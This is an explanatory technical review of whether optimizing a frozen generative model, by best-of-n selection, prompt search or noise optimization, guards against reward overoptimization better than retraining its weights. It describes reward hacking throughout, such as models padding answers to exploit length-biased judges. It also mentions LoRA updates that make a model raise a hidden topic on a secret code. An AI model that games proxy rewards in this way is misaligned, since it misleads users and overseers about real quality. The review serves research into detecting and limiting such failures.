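# Steering a Frozen Model Versus Updating Its Weights as Protection Against Overoptimization

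## How a model can be pushed toward a score with or without retraining

A generative model produces text, images or other data based on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want more of some quality than training delivers, such as more helpful answers or prettier pictures, so they express that quality as a score a computer can calculate and push the model toward higher scores. They can train the model further, which changes its weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions, choose the random numbers it starts from, alter the signals inside it while it runs, or generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

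The base model is the model before anyone optimized it for the score in question, though it may already have had a good deal of other training. A frozen model keeps the base model's weights while something else changes. A weight update is any change to the weights, and there are several ways to make one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of doing either with fewer resources. It leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the addition can be the product of two thin matrices of width 8, which hold about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Anyone can detach the addition later, but while it is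 attached it alters the model's computation as other retraining does, so LoRA counts as a weight update.

Researchers disagree about how much freezing a model's weights protects against overoptimization. Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, hypothesize that changing a fast generator's parameters tends to destroy knowledge from its original training, so they keep it frozen. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that the danger depends on which outputs a method can reach, how hard it searches and where the score is wrong, and that no ranking of methods holds in every case.

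### When the score and the goal come apart

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes. It may come from a test suite, an AI judge or a reward model, which is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. The true reward is the quality people wanted. Nobody can compute it directly, so researchers estimate it from evidence independent of the proxy, such as expert review or tests that someone else wrote. Wahi warns against treating that evidence as infallible.

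A judge can end up giving longer answers higher marks without anyone intending it. Human raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may mistake length for thoroughness, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026). Longer responses are therefore overrepresented among the preferred examples in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that this is how reward models come to use length as a proxy for quality. Pushing a model toward such a judge's score may help at first, since some short answers leave things out. Past a certain point, the model pads its answers with repetition and empty phrases, which makes them worse even as the score keeps rising.

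Overoptimization is pushing the proxy reward so far that the true reward falls. Reward hacking is behavior, in this case the padding, that earns proxy reward by exploiting an error in it. Hacking can happen without overoptimization. If the padding raises the proxy reward but leaves the answers exactly as useful as before, the true reward has not fallen.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may earn high proxy reward on fresh examples too, because the problem is what that reward measures.

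Errors in a score harm selection only when they change how answers are ranked. A judge that adds ten points to every answer still ranks them as the true reward would. Errors that do change the ranking can favor a trait, such as length, or penalize it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models' scores for brief and wordy versions of correct answers to school math problems. An older model scored the wordy versions higher, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and scored them lower.

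Every optimization method can exploit a judge that gives longer answers higher scores. According to Wahi, weight updates can make the model verbose, selection can keep the longest of several candidates, and a prompt optimizer can add an instruction to elaborate.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

A model defines a probability for each output it might produce, and optimization shifts those probabilities. The usual measure of the shift is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). With P for the new distribution and Q for the base model's, it is

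D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose a base model gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time, and after optimization it gives the long one 80 percent of the time. The divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

A model that gave the long answer every time would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. With the base model first, the same move from 50/50 to 80/20 gives 0.22 nats. This asymmetry means the divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it "KL distance". Real models have far too many possible outputs to sum over, so researchers sample outputs from the new model and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models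 assign to them.

The divergence does not measure quality. A shift toward better answers and a shift toward padding can both come to 0.19 nats, which is one reason a small divergence cannot by itself rule out hacking.

### The target that many methods share

A common way of limiting drift is to charge for it. The optimizer then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where the positive number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

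p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z.

Here r(x) is the reward of output x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert shows that substituting p* into the objective gives β · ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out for the reinforcement learning of language models, and trace the formula to older work in information theory.

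In the two-answer example, suppose the judge scores the long answer one point higher than the short one. With β at 0.72, the factor exp(1/0.72) is about 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is the 80/20 split above. Halving β squares the factor and raises the long answer's probability to about 94 percent. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to whatever scores highest, and as β grows large, the distribution approaches the base model's. An output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its score, but a rare output can become dominant. For example, an output with a one-in-a-million chance needs a reward advantage of about 14β to become as likely as all the others combined.

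The formula for p* doesn't include the model's weights, so a retrained model and a frozen model with suitable sampling could both reach p*. They would then give the same outputs at the same rates. Those outputs would include padding, because the only r available in practice is the proxy reward. Any difference between the two models' outputs must come from how each method deviates from p* in practice.

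Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty updates the model's weights to approach the tilted distribution p*. For frozen language models, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the same goal as sampling approximately from p* using only draws from the base model and reward evaluations. Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, drifts from the base model by no more than ln n nats, but it approximates p* only under some assumptions. A softer variant picks one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and its gap from p* shrinks in proportion to 1/n, according to work reviewed in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. For image generators, *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) applies the tilt to each generation step, and Shin and colleagues apply it to the starting noise. Prompt optimization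 and activation steering usually have no such target, so the search is for an instruction or vector that raises the score, and the resulting drift isn't set in advance.

### Where each method acts

Given the text so far, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

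A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, works differently, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Training adds noise to real images until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the process step by step. To make a new image, the program starts from fresh random noise and applies the network repeatedly, producing coarse structure first and fine detail later. Newer "few-step" generators need only one to four passes. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image, so for a given prompt, choosing the noise means choosing the image.

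These two procedures offer six places to intervene.

| Place | What changes | How long the change usually lasts | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters, or a LoRA addition to them | All later requests | Numbers that are hard to interpret |
| Prompt | Instructions, examples or stored notes; prompt optimization searches for them automatically | Every request that reuses the text | The text itself |
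| Starting noise | The random input of an image generator; noise optimization adjusts it to raise the proxy reward | One image | Numbers without evident meaning |
| Activations | The signals between a model's layers; activation steering usually adds a vector to them | Every request run with the vector | The vector, its position and its strength |
| Generation steps | The partly finished output; guidance adds a correction at each step | One output | The rule for the correction and a log of its effects |
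| Choice among outputs | Which candidate the user receives | One output | All candidates and their scores |

The third column helps show how far a mistake can spread. Wahi observes that a misleading explanation from one round of refinement may affect one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Best-of-n carries over only its scorer between requests, but a scorer biased toward length will keep favoring padded candidates.

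Some methods that leave the main model frozen still train another network. Searching for good noise separately for each picture is slow, so Shin and colleagues train a second network with reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. This network turns ordinary noise into noise from which the frozen generator makes high-scoring outputs. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes a counterpart for prompts called Promptist, which learns by reinforcement learning to rewrite users' requests for an image generator. In both cases the generator's weights don't change, but the system gains new weights that are fitted to the proxy, reused across requests, and about as hard to interpret as any others. A system with a frozen generator may therefore still have learned a great deal. The survey lists reward hacking as a risk of steering by an external reward at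 generation time, as well as of reinforcement learning.

### Three tests: preservation, resistance to hacking, auditability

Preservation is the extent to which the base model's properties survive. Researchers measure it by drift, usually as KL divergence, and by lost performance on tasks unrelated to the score. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured both in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small language model on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six general benchmarks. At equal skill on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The KL divergence from the base model on the new task, with the base model as the first argument, predicted this loss, explaining 96 percent of the variance in a toy image-classification experiment and 71 percent in the language models. In the toy experiment, supervised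 training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the size of the shift seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

Later results are less consistent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative on one of two datasets, though each combination of model and task had only six data points. Divergence is therefore a useful warning but a poor substitute for testing the old abilities. For images, Shin and colleagues score fidelity to the prompt and variety among the pictures separately.

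A frozen model trivially passes this test with the intervention off, because its weights are unchanged. The test is therefore informative only when the intervention is running.

Resistance to hacking depends on what happens to the true reward as the proxy reward rises. The sign of hacking is a stretch of optimization in which the proxy rises while an independent measure falls. Lambert reproduces an early example from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against the first reward model and tracked its score on the second. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. A method that barely raises the proxy will look safe for that reason alone, so fair comparisons match methods at equal proxy reward or equal drift. If the proxy and the independent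 measure both favor longer responses, the independent measure will not reveal padding.

Auditability depends on what a reviewer can read, log and undo. Prompts are the easiest to read, though Wahi cautions that even a short, legible edit can change behavior in ways nobody foresees. Weight changes are the hardest to read, but they can sometimes be interpreted. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built thousands of LoRA updates, each of which made a model bring up a hidden topic when a secret code appeared. They then trained another adapter that makes such a model describe its own change. On 100 unseen updates, the descriptions averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on twenty ordinary questions that omitted the code. The adapter was essentially useless on updates that taught news stories.

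Developers can log all six interventions by recording the noise, the vector, every rejected candidate or the full training data. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights or detaching a LoRA addition brings back the base model as completely as deleting a line from a prompt does, so reversibility is less of an advantage for frozen models than it may seem.

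## Best-of-n sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can optimize the same language model against the same reward model, but only reinforcement learning changes the weights. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of whether frozen weights protect against overoptimization. By 2022, researchers had seen both methods overoptimize, but tracking the true reward meant paying people to judge many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing the human judges with a second, larger reward model.

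### A gold reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues called this stand-in the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as the true reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose.

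One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a single draw, the model gave a rambling answer about mussels. With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 draws, the top answer described a tornado. It had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 draws, the top answer defined a pothole.

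The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it was also an imperfect judge. The authors say their main limitation is that the experiment captures how the proxy differs from the gold model, but not how the gold model differs from what people want.

### The fitted curves

The gold score jumps around for a single question, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and R the gain in gold score. The best fits were

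best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a governs the early gain and b the later loss, with separate values for each method. The authors chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so it returns to the base model's score at twice the peak's d, or four times its divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to the base model's score at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own peak.

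Larger proxy models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then adds half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward keeps rising. For it to fall, the errors must get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the bias toward length as an example.

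### How much divergence each method spent

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n, so going from 1,000 to 60,000 candidates raised it only from about 6 nats to about 10. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each update starts from the already altered model, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

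"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against comparing methods by KL divergence alone, so such a comparison doesn't establish that best-of-n is more efficient or more dangerous than reinforcement learning. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising either score. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior substantially.

At equal proxy reward, however, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, then reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Freezing the weights therefore gave no general advantage at equal proxy reward in this experiment. The result comes from one reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with mostly default settings, so the exact ordering may not carry over to others.

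A KL penalty didn't help much either. It let the model earn more proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't raise the gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. The paper cautions that this finding may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

A larger follow-up suggests that much of the difference between the two methods comes from the path reinforcement learning takes during training, and little from the distribution it is aimed at. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They compared best-of-n, for n up to 8,192, with an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights a pool of base-model answers toward the reward-tilted distribution. For both, the highest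 gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That formula explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variance across their settings.

They also derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The derivation assumes true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the limit applies to any method of using the comparisons, whether it retrains the model or selects among its answers.

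The formula also suggests how strongly to optimize. Divergence much beyond ln(pM) can't increase true reward further, but it can still introduce errors. Ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

### Why a small divergence can hide a rare error

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It comes from ranking all possible answers by proxy score and giving each a percentile u, from 0 to 1. A single draw is uniformly distributed on this scale, and the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The formula is the exact KL divergence of that density from the uniform one.

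Many papers treated this formula as the true divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for multiple-choice questions.

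The table shows the bound and two consequences of selection. The third column covers a hypothetical case in which one answer in a thousand contains an error that earns the highest proxy score.

| Candidates (n) | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Chance of returning the one-in-a-thousand error | Chance of returning an answer from the lower half of the proxy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 6% |
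| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | Practically 100% | Practically zero |

A divergence of six nats is enough to turn a rare error into the usual answer. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity, so moving all the probability onto a one-in-a-thousand answer produces a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

Unlike a KL limit, best-of-n guarantees that no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was in the original model. If an error originally had a probability of one in a million, a retrained model could make it in 10 percent of its answers while diverging from the original by about 1.06 nats. Best-of-16 can diverge by up to 1.84 nats, but it can raise the error's probability to at most 16 in a million. A retrained model can therefore make rare errors more often than best-of-n even when its divergence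 is equal or smaller.

This matters most when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not protect against such errors, because a model can get enormous proxy reward from a tiny share of its outputs. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, since the reward it can reach grows only with a power of ln n. Best-of-n is safer than a KL penalty in this respect because it limits how far it can raise an output's probability, so a method that froze the weights without such a limit wouldn't share the advantage.

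### How the true reward changes with n

The gold scores in the 2022 experiment rose and then fell, but that isn't the only possible pattern. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four. As selection gets stronger, the true reward may:

- rise throughout;
- rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking;
- fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking;
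- fall from the start.

They compare the second pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. Likewise, taking the top score from a larger pool raises the chance of picking an answer whose score is too high.

Their theorem on the "inevitability" of reward hacking shows that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It doesn't show that the true reward must eventually fall. The theorem applies when stronger selection keeps raising the odds of a higher proxy score relative to any lower one. The proportional change in probability must also be a continuous, increasing function of the proxy score. Best-of-n meets both conditions.

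As stated, the theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, but its conclusion fails for some such rewards. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. The chance that best-of-n selects a good answer is then 40 percent with one draw, 61 percent with three, 5 percent with fifty and 99 percent with 5,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. A developer who sees a single peak at small n should not assume there isn't another at larger n.

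Khalaf and colleagues also introduced Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring candidate. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method lets a frozen model nearly match the reward-tilted distribution, which is the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. At equal average proxy reward, the two distributions' divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007 nats.

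HedgeTune, a procedure from the same authors, calculates how strongly to select. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and independent true-reward scores, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It uses these to find the strength at which slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower the true reward. For the softer variant of best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favors high scores, this is the point where the proxy and true rewards are no longer correlated among the answers it returns.

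In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers, the proxy was misleading for only the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, a tuned soft selection achieved about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n. A more realistic test used small proxy models trained on preferences from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these proxies conflicted with the true reward from the start, and in those cases the best policy was not to select at all.

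Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor. But tuning can't fix the proxy, and it requires true-reward scores that are reliable for the answers the proxy overrates.

### What reward errors cost as n grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much true reward best-of-n can lose. They measured its regret, the amount by which its average true reward falls short of that of some better model chosen for comparison. For large enough n, the regret is at most of the order of

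C/n + √(n · ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on ordinary answers from the base model, and C measures coverage, or how well the base model already covers the better model's answers. Formally, C is the average, over the better model's answers, of that model's probability divided by the base model's. If the better model always gives an answer that the base model gives 1 percent of the time, C is 100.

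The first term is the regret from searching too little, and it shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term is the regret from trusting the proxy too much. Since best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, it can also multiply the average squared error by up to n. With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000, where the bound no longer rules out any level of regret. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret does grow at about this rate, so the growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

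Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n sampling has regret on the order of (C · ε²)^(1/3), whereas the best guarantee any method can achieve is on the order of √(C · ε²). For C = 4 and ε = 0.01, these are about 0.07 and 0.02. No single value of n works well both for finding good answers and for limiting reliance on the proxy.

That criticism depends on how performance and error are measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the numerical size of their errors may mean little. They instead judge a method by how often its answers beat the base model's, and a reward model by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen. Both analyses find that it is prone to reward hacking when n is too large,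 so the dispute is about how good it can be when n is tuned.

### Pessimistic selection

InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative from Huang and colleagues, allows the number of candidates to be set independently of the degree of trust in the proxy. Best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest score, and the reward-tilted distribution favors high scores exponentially. The pessimistic method weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to answers below it. The program estimates the threshold from the pool, then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. An answer with an extreme score gets some preference, but other answers above the threshold can still be chosen.

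With the right setting, the method achieves the √(C · ε²) rate. For any fixed setting, its regret also stays below a limit that doesn't rise with n. Performance can still fall within that limit as n grows, if a smaller pool happened to do better than the guarantee.

The pessimistic method's practical gains were uneven. In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 candidates, plain best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy on school math problems by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, plain best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the pessimistic method did, by 13.1 percent compared with 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The authors suspect that right-or-wrong tasks favor best-of-n, because their theory predicts that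 it does nearly as well as possible on them. The comparison used the pessimistic method's best setting but did not tune n for best-of-n.

Yu, Wu and Block consider that method too conservative because it discourages unusual answers even where the proxy is reliable. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026), they proposed lowering the scores of individual answers instead. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers from the base model. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they used its error to measure how unfamiliar the answer is. The final score is the proxy reward minus a multiple of that error, and the candidate with the highest score is chosen.

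The method was tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH-500) and a set of varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
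| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At 512 candidates, the penalty added 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BigBench-Hard. The predictor had trained only on GSM8K problems, so some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, however, the combined score at 512 candidates did worse than the reward model alone with a well-chosen n. Choosing the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model did better than both of these methods. Apparently, the reward model ranked answers poorly on those tasks, and the penalty helped mainly by counteracting its rankings.

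Pessimism can also make selection miss good answers. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of pessimism depends on the prompt. Less pessimistic selection finds better answers when high scores are rare and moderate, while more pessimistic selection works better when many candidates score near the top of the scale. Their method uses the scores to estimate which case applies and adjusts the selection rule for each prompt.

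### Best-of-n on the three tests

Best-of-n sampling helps preserve the base model's behavior because it returns only outputs the base model could have produced. This is usually also true of a retrained language model, though some of its outputs may have been very unlikely before training. The more useful guarantee is that best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. There is no comparable limit on how much less likely it can make outputs with low proxy scores. With 16 candidates, outputs in the lower half of the proxy ranking are almost never selected, so any variety or plainness found only in those outputs is almost entirely lost.

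Best-of-n offers no general resistance to hacking. Its true reward can peak and then fall much as it does under reinforcement learning, and Wahi obtains the same pattern in an exact calculation. The number of candidates limits how far best-of-n can optimize, because each further nat of KL divergence from the original model takes about 2.7 times as many. A developer who keeps n small therefore also keeps rare errors rare, but this protection comes from limited optimization and weakens as generating candidates gets easier.

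Selection's clearest advantage over reinforcement learning is that it is easier to audit. With a log of the candidates, a reviewer can see which answers were rejected, run a different judge over the same pool, and check whether the chosen answer changes. In the riddle about holes and water, such a log could show that the reward model scored a tornado above "A sponge", but not why, because the reason lies in the reward model's weights. Pessimistic selection with a trained predictor adds a second network that is just as hard to interpret.

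Best-of-n sampling requires n generations and n scores for every request, whereas reinforcement learning does its search once, during training. To avoid this repeated computation, developers may train a model to imitate the selected outputs. As Beirami and colleagues note, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs in this way. The resulting model generates only one response per request, but its weights have changed, there are no rejected candidates to inspect, and the n-fold cap is no longer guaranteed to hold.

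## Optimizing the starting noise of an image generator

Best-of-n also works for image generators, but it finds a good picture only if one of its random noise vectors produces one. Noise optimization instead starts from one random vector and uses the reward to guide changes to it. This can raise the reward much more, which makes it a harder test of whether a frozen generator resists overoptimization.

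### The basic procedure

For a given prompt, a generator that adds no further randomness is a function g that turns a noise vector z into a picture g(z). A reward model r then scores the picture. If both are neural networks, a computer can calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each number in z. The list of these responses is the gradient. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a noise vector at random.
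2. Generate the picture.
3. Score the picture with the proxy reward.
4. Work backward from the score, through the reward model and the generator, to get the gradient for the noise.
5. Move the noise a small distance along the gradient and return to step 2.

Fine-tuning on a reward can use much the same calculation, but it applies the gradient to the weights instead of the noise.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, studied this procedure as a general alternative to fine-tuning. They ran Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) on Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, with 50 denoising steps. It starts from 16,384 random numbers, four for each cell of a 64-by-64 compressed picture. The sampler they chose also adds fresh noise at every step. DNO adjusts both the starting noise and the added noise, more than 800,000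 numbers per picture.

That much freedom let DNO raise the reward, a widely used aesthetic score, from the base model's average of 5.37 to 8.59 with about five minutes of computing per picture. Best-of-n reached 6.53 in ten minutes. AlignProp, which fine-tunes the weights with gradients from the reward, reached 8.94 after about 12 hours of training. Freezing the weights therefore did little to limit how far the search could raise the proxy reward.

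Some scores, such as the size of the compressed image file, have no usable gradient. For these, DNO generates pictures from slightly altered noise and estimates the gradient from the changes in score.

Tang and colleagues also documented how the search goes wrong. They prompted the model for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the average value of all the pixels. After about 20 steps the picture looked more like a blue duck, and after 50 steps the duck was white, although none of the model's weights had changed.

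### Typical and improbable noise

Tang and colleagues traced such failures to the noise. A diffusion model trains on random Gaussian noise, so it may behave unpredictably when given noise unlike any it saw in training.

Each of the 16,384 numbers in a Gaussian noise vector comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector's squared length is the sum of the squares of these numbers. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages 16,384, and the length is close to the square root of that, 128. The length's standard deviation is only about 0.7, and the chance of drawing a vector shorter than 120 is below one in 10²⁷.

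The all-zero vector is therefore extremely atypical, even though the Gaussian density is highest there. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in so many dimensions there is vastly more volume at a distance of 128 from the center than near it. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real sequence has about 600 heads because there are so many more such sequences. When Tang and colleagues fed all-zero noise to Stable Diffusion, the picture contained nothing recognizable.

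A vector can have a normal length and still not look like random noise. They built another vector by drawing a quarter of the numbers at random and repeating them four times. Its length was about 128, as usual, but the picture was poor again. To catch patterns like this, they split the vector into pairs of numbers and check whether the pairs have the average, spread and correlation expected of random noise, then repeat the check on many random shufflings of the vector. The optimizer maximizes the reward plus a term that falls as the noise becomes less plausible.

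This penalty slowed the search slightly and made the pictures match their prompts better. At nearly equal brightness, black animals were more likely to stay black. The penalty also helped when DNO maximized a more realistic reward, the aesthetic score. Without the penalty, the pictures' ratings fell on two other reward models trained on human preferences, HPSv2 and PickScore, and adding it prevented the drop.

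The same year, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, made noise optimization much faster. Earlier methods had taken 10 to 40 minutes per picture, largely because each gradient had to pass back through many denoising steps. ReNO (reward-based noise optimization) used generators that need only one step, and completed 50 rounds of optimization in 20 to 50 seconds. Its penalty considers only the length of the noise. To the reward it adds

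K(z) = (d − 1) · ln‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where d is the number of dimensions and ‖z‖ is the length. K is highest at a length of √(d − 1), or about 128 for 16,384 dimensions. Since K depends on nothing else, it would not detect the repeated pattern described above.

Eyring and colleagues argued that a well-calibrated one-step generator with frozen weights should not show reward hacking if the noise stays near its usual distribution. They still limited the number of rounds, because the noise with the highest reward may exploit the reward models. They also combined four reward models, so that the strengths of one might make up for the weaknesses of another.

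The results suggest that combining the reward models mattered. Optimizing only CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, raised color accuracy in pictures from the generator SD-Turbo from 0.55 to 0.66 but lowered a separate aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. With all four reward models, color accuracy reached 0.78 and the aesthetic score rose to 5.70. The weights were frozen and the length penalty applied in both cases, so these two measures did not prevent the aesthetic score from falling when only CLIPScore was optimized.

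When ReNO used the four rewards together, crowd workers preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it in 77 percent of comparisons. The pictures also became more varied, as the average similarity between pictures made from 50 random starts for the same prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.71.

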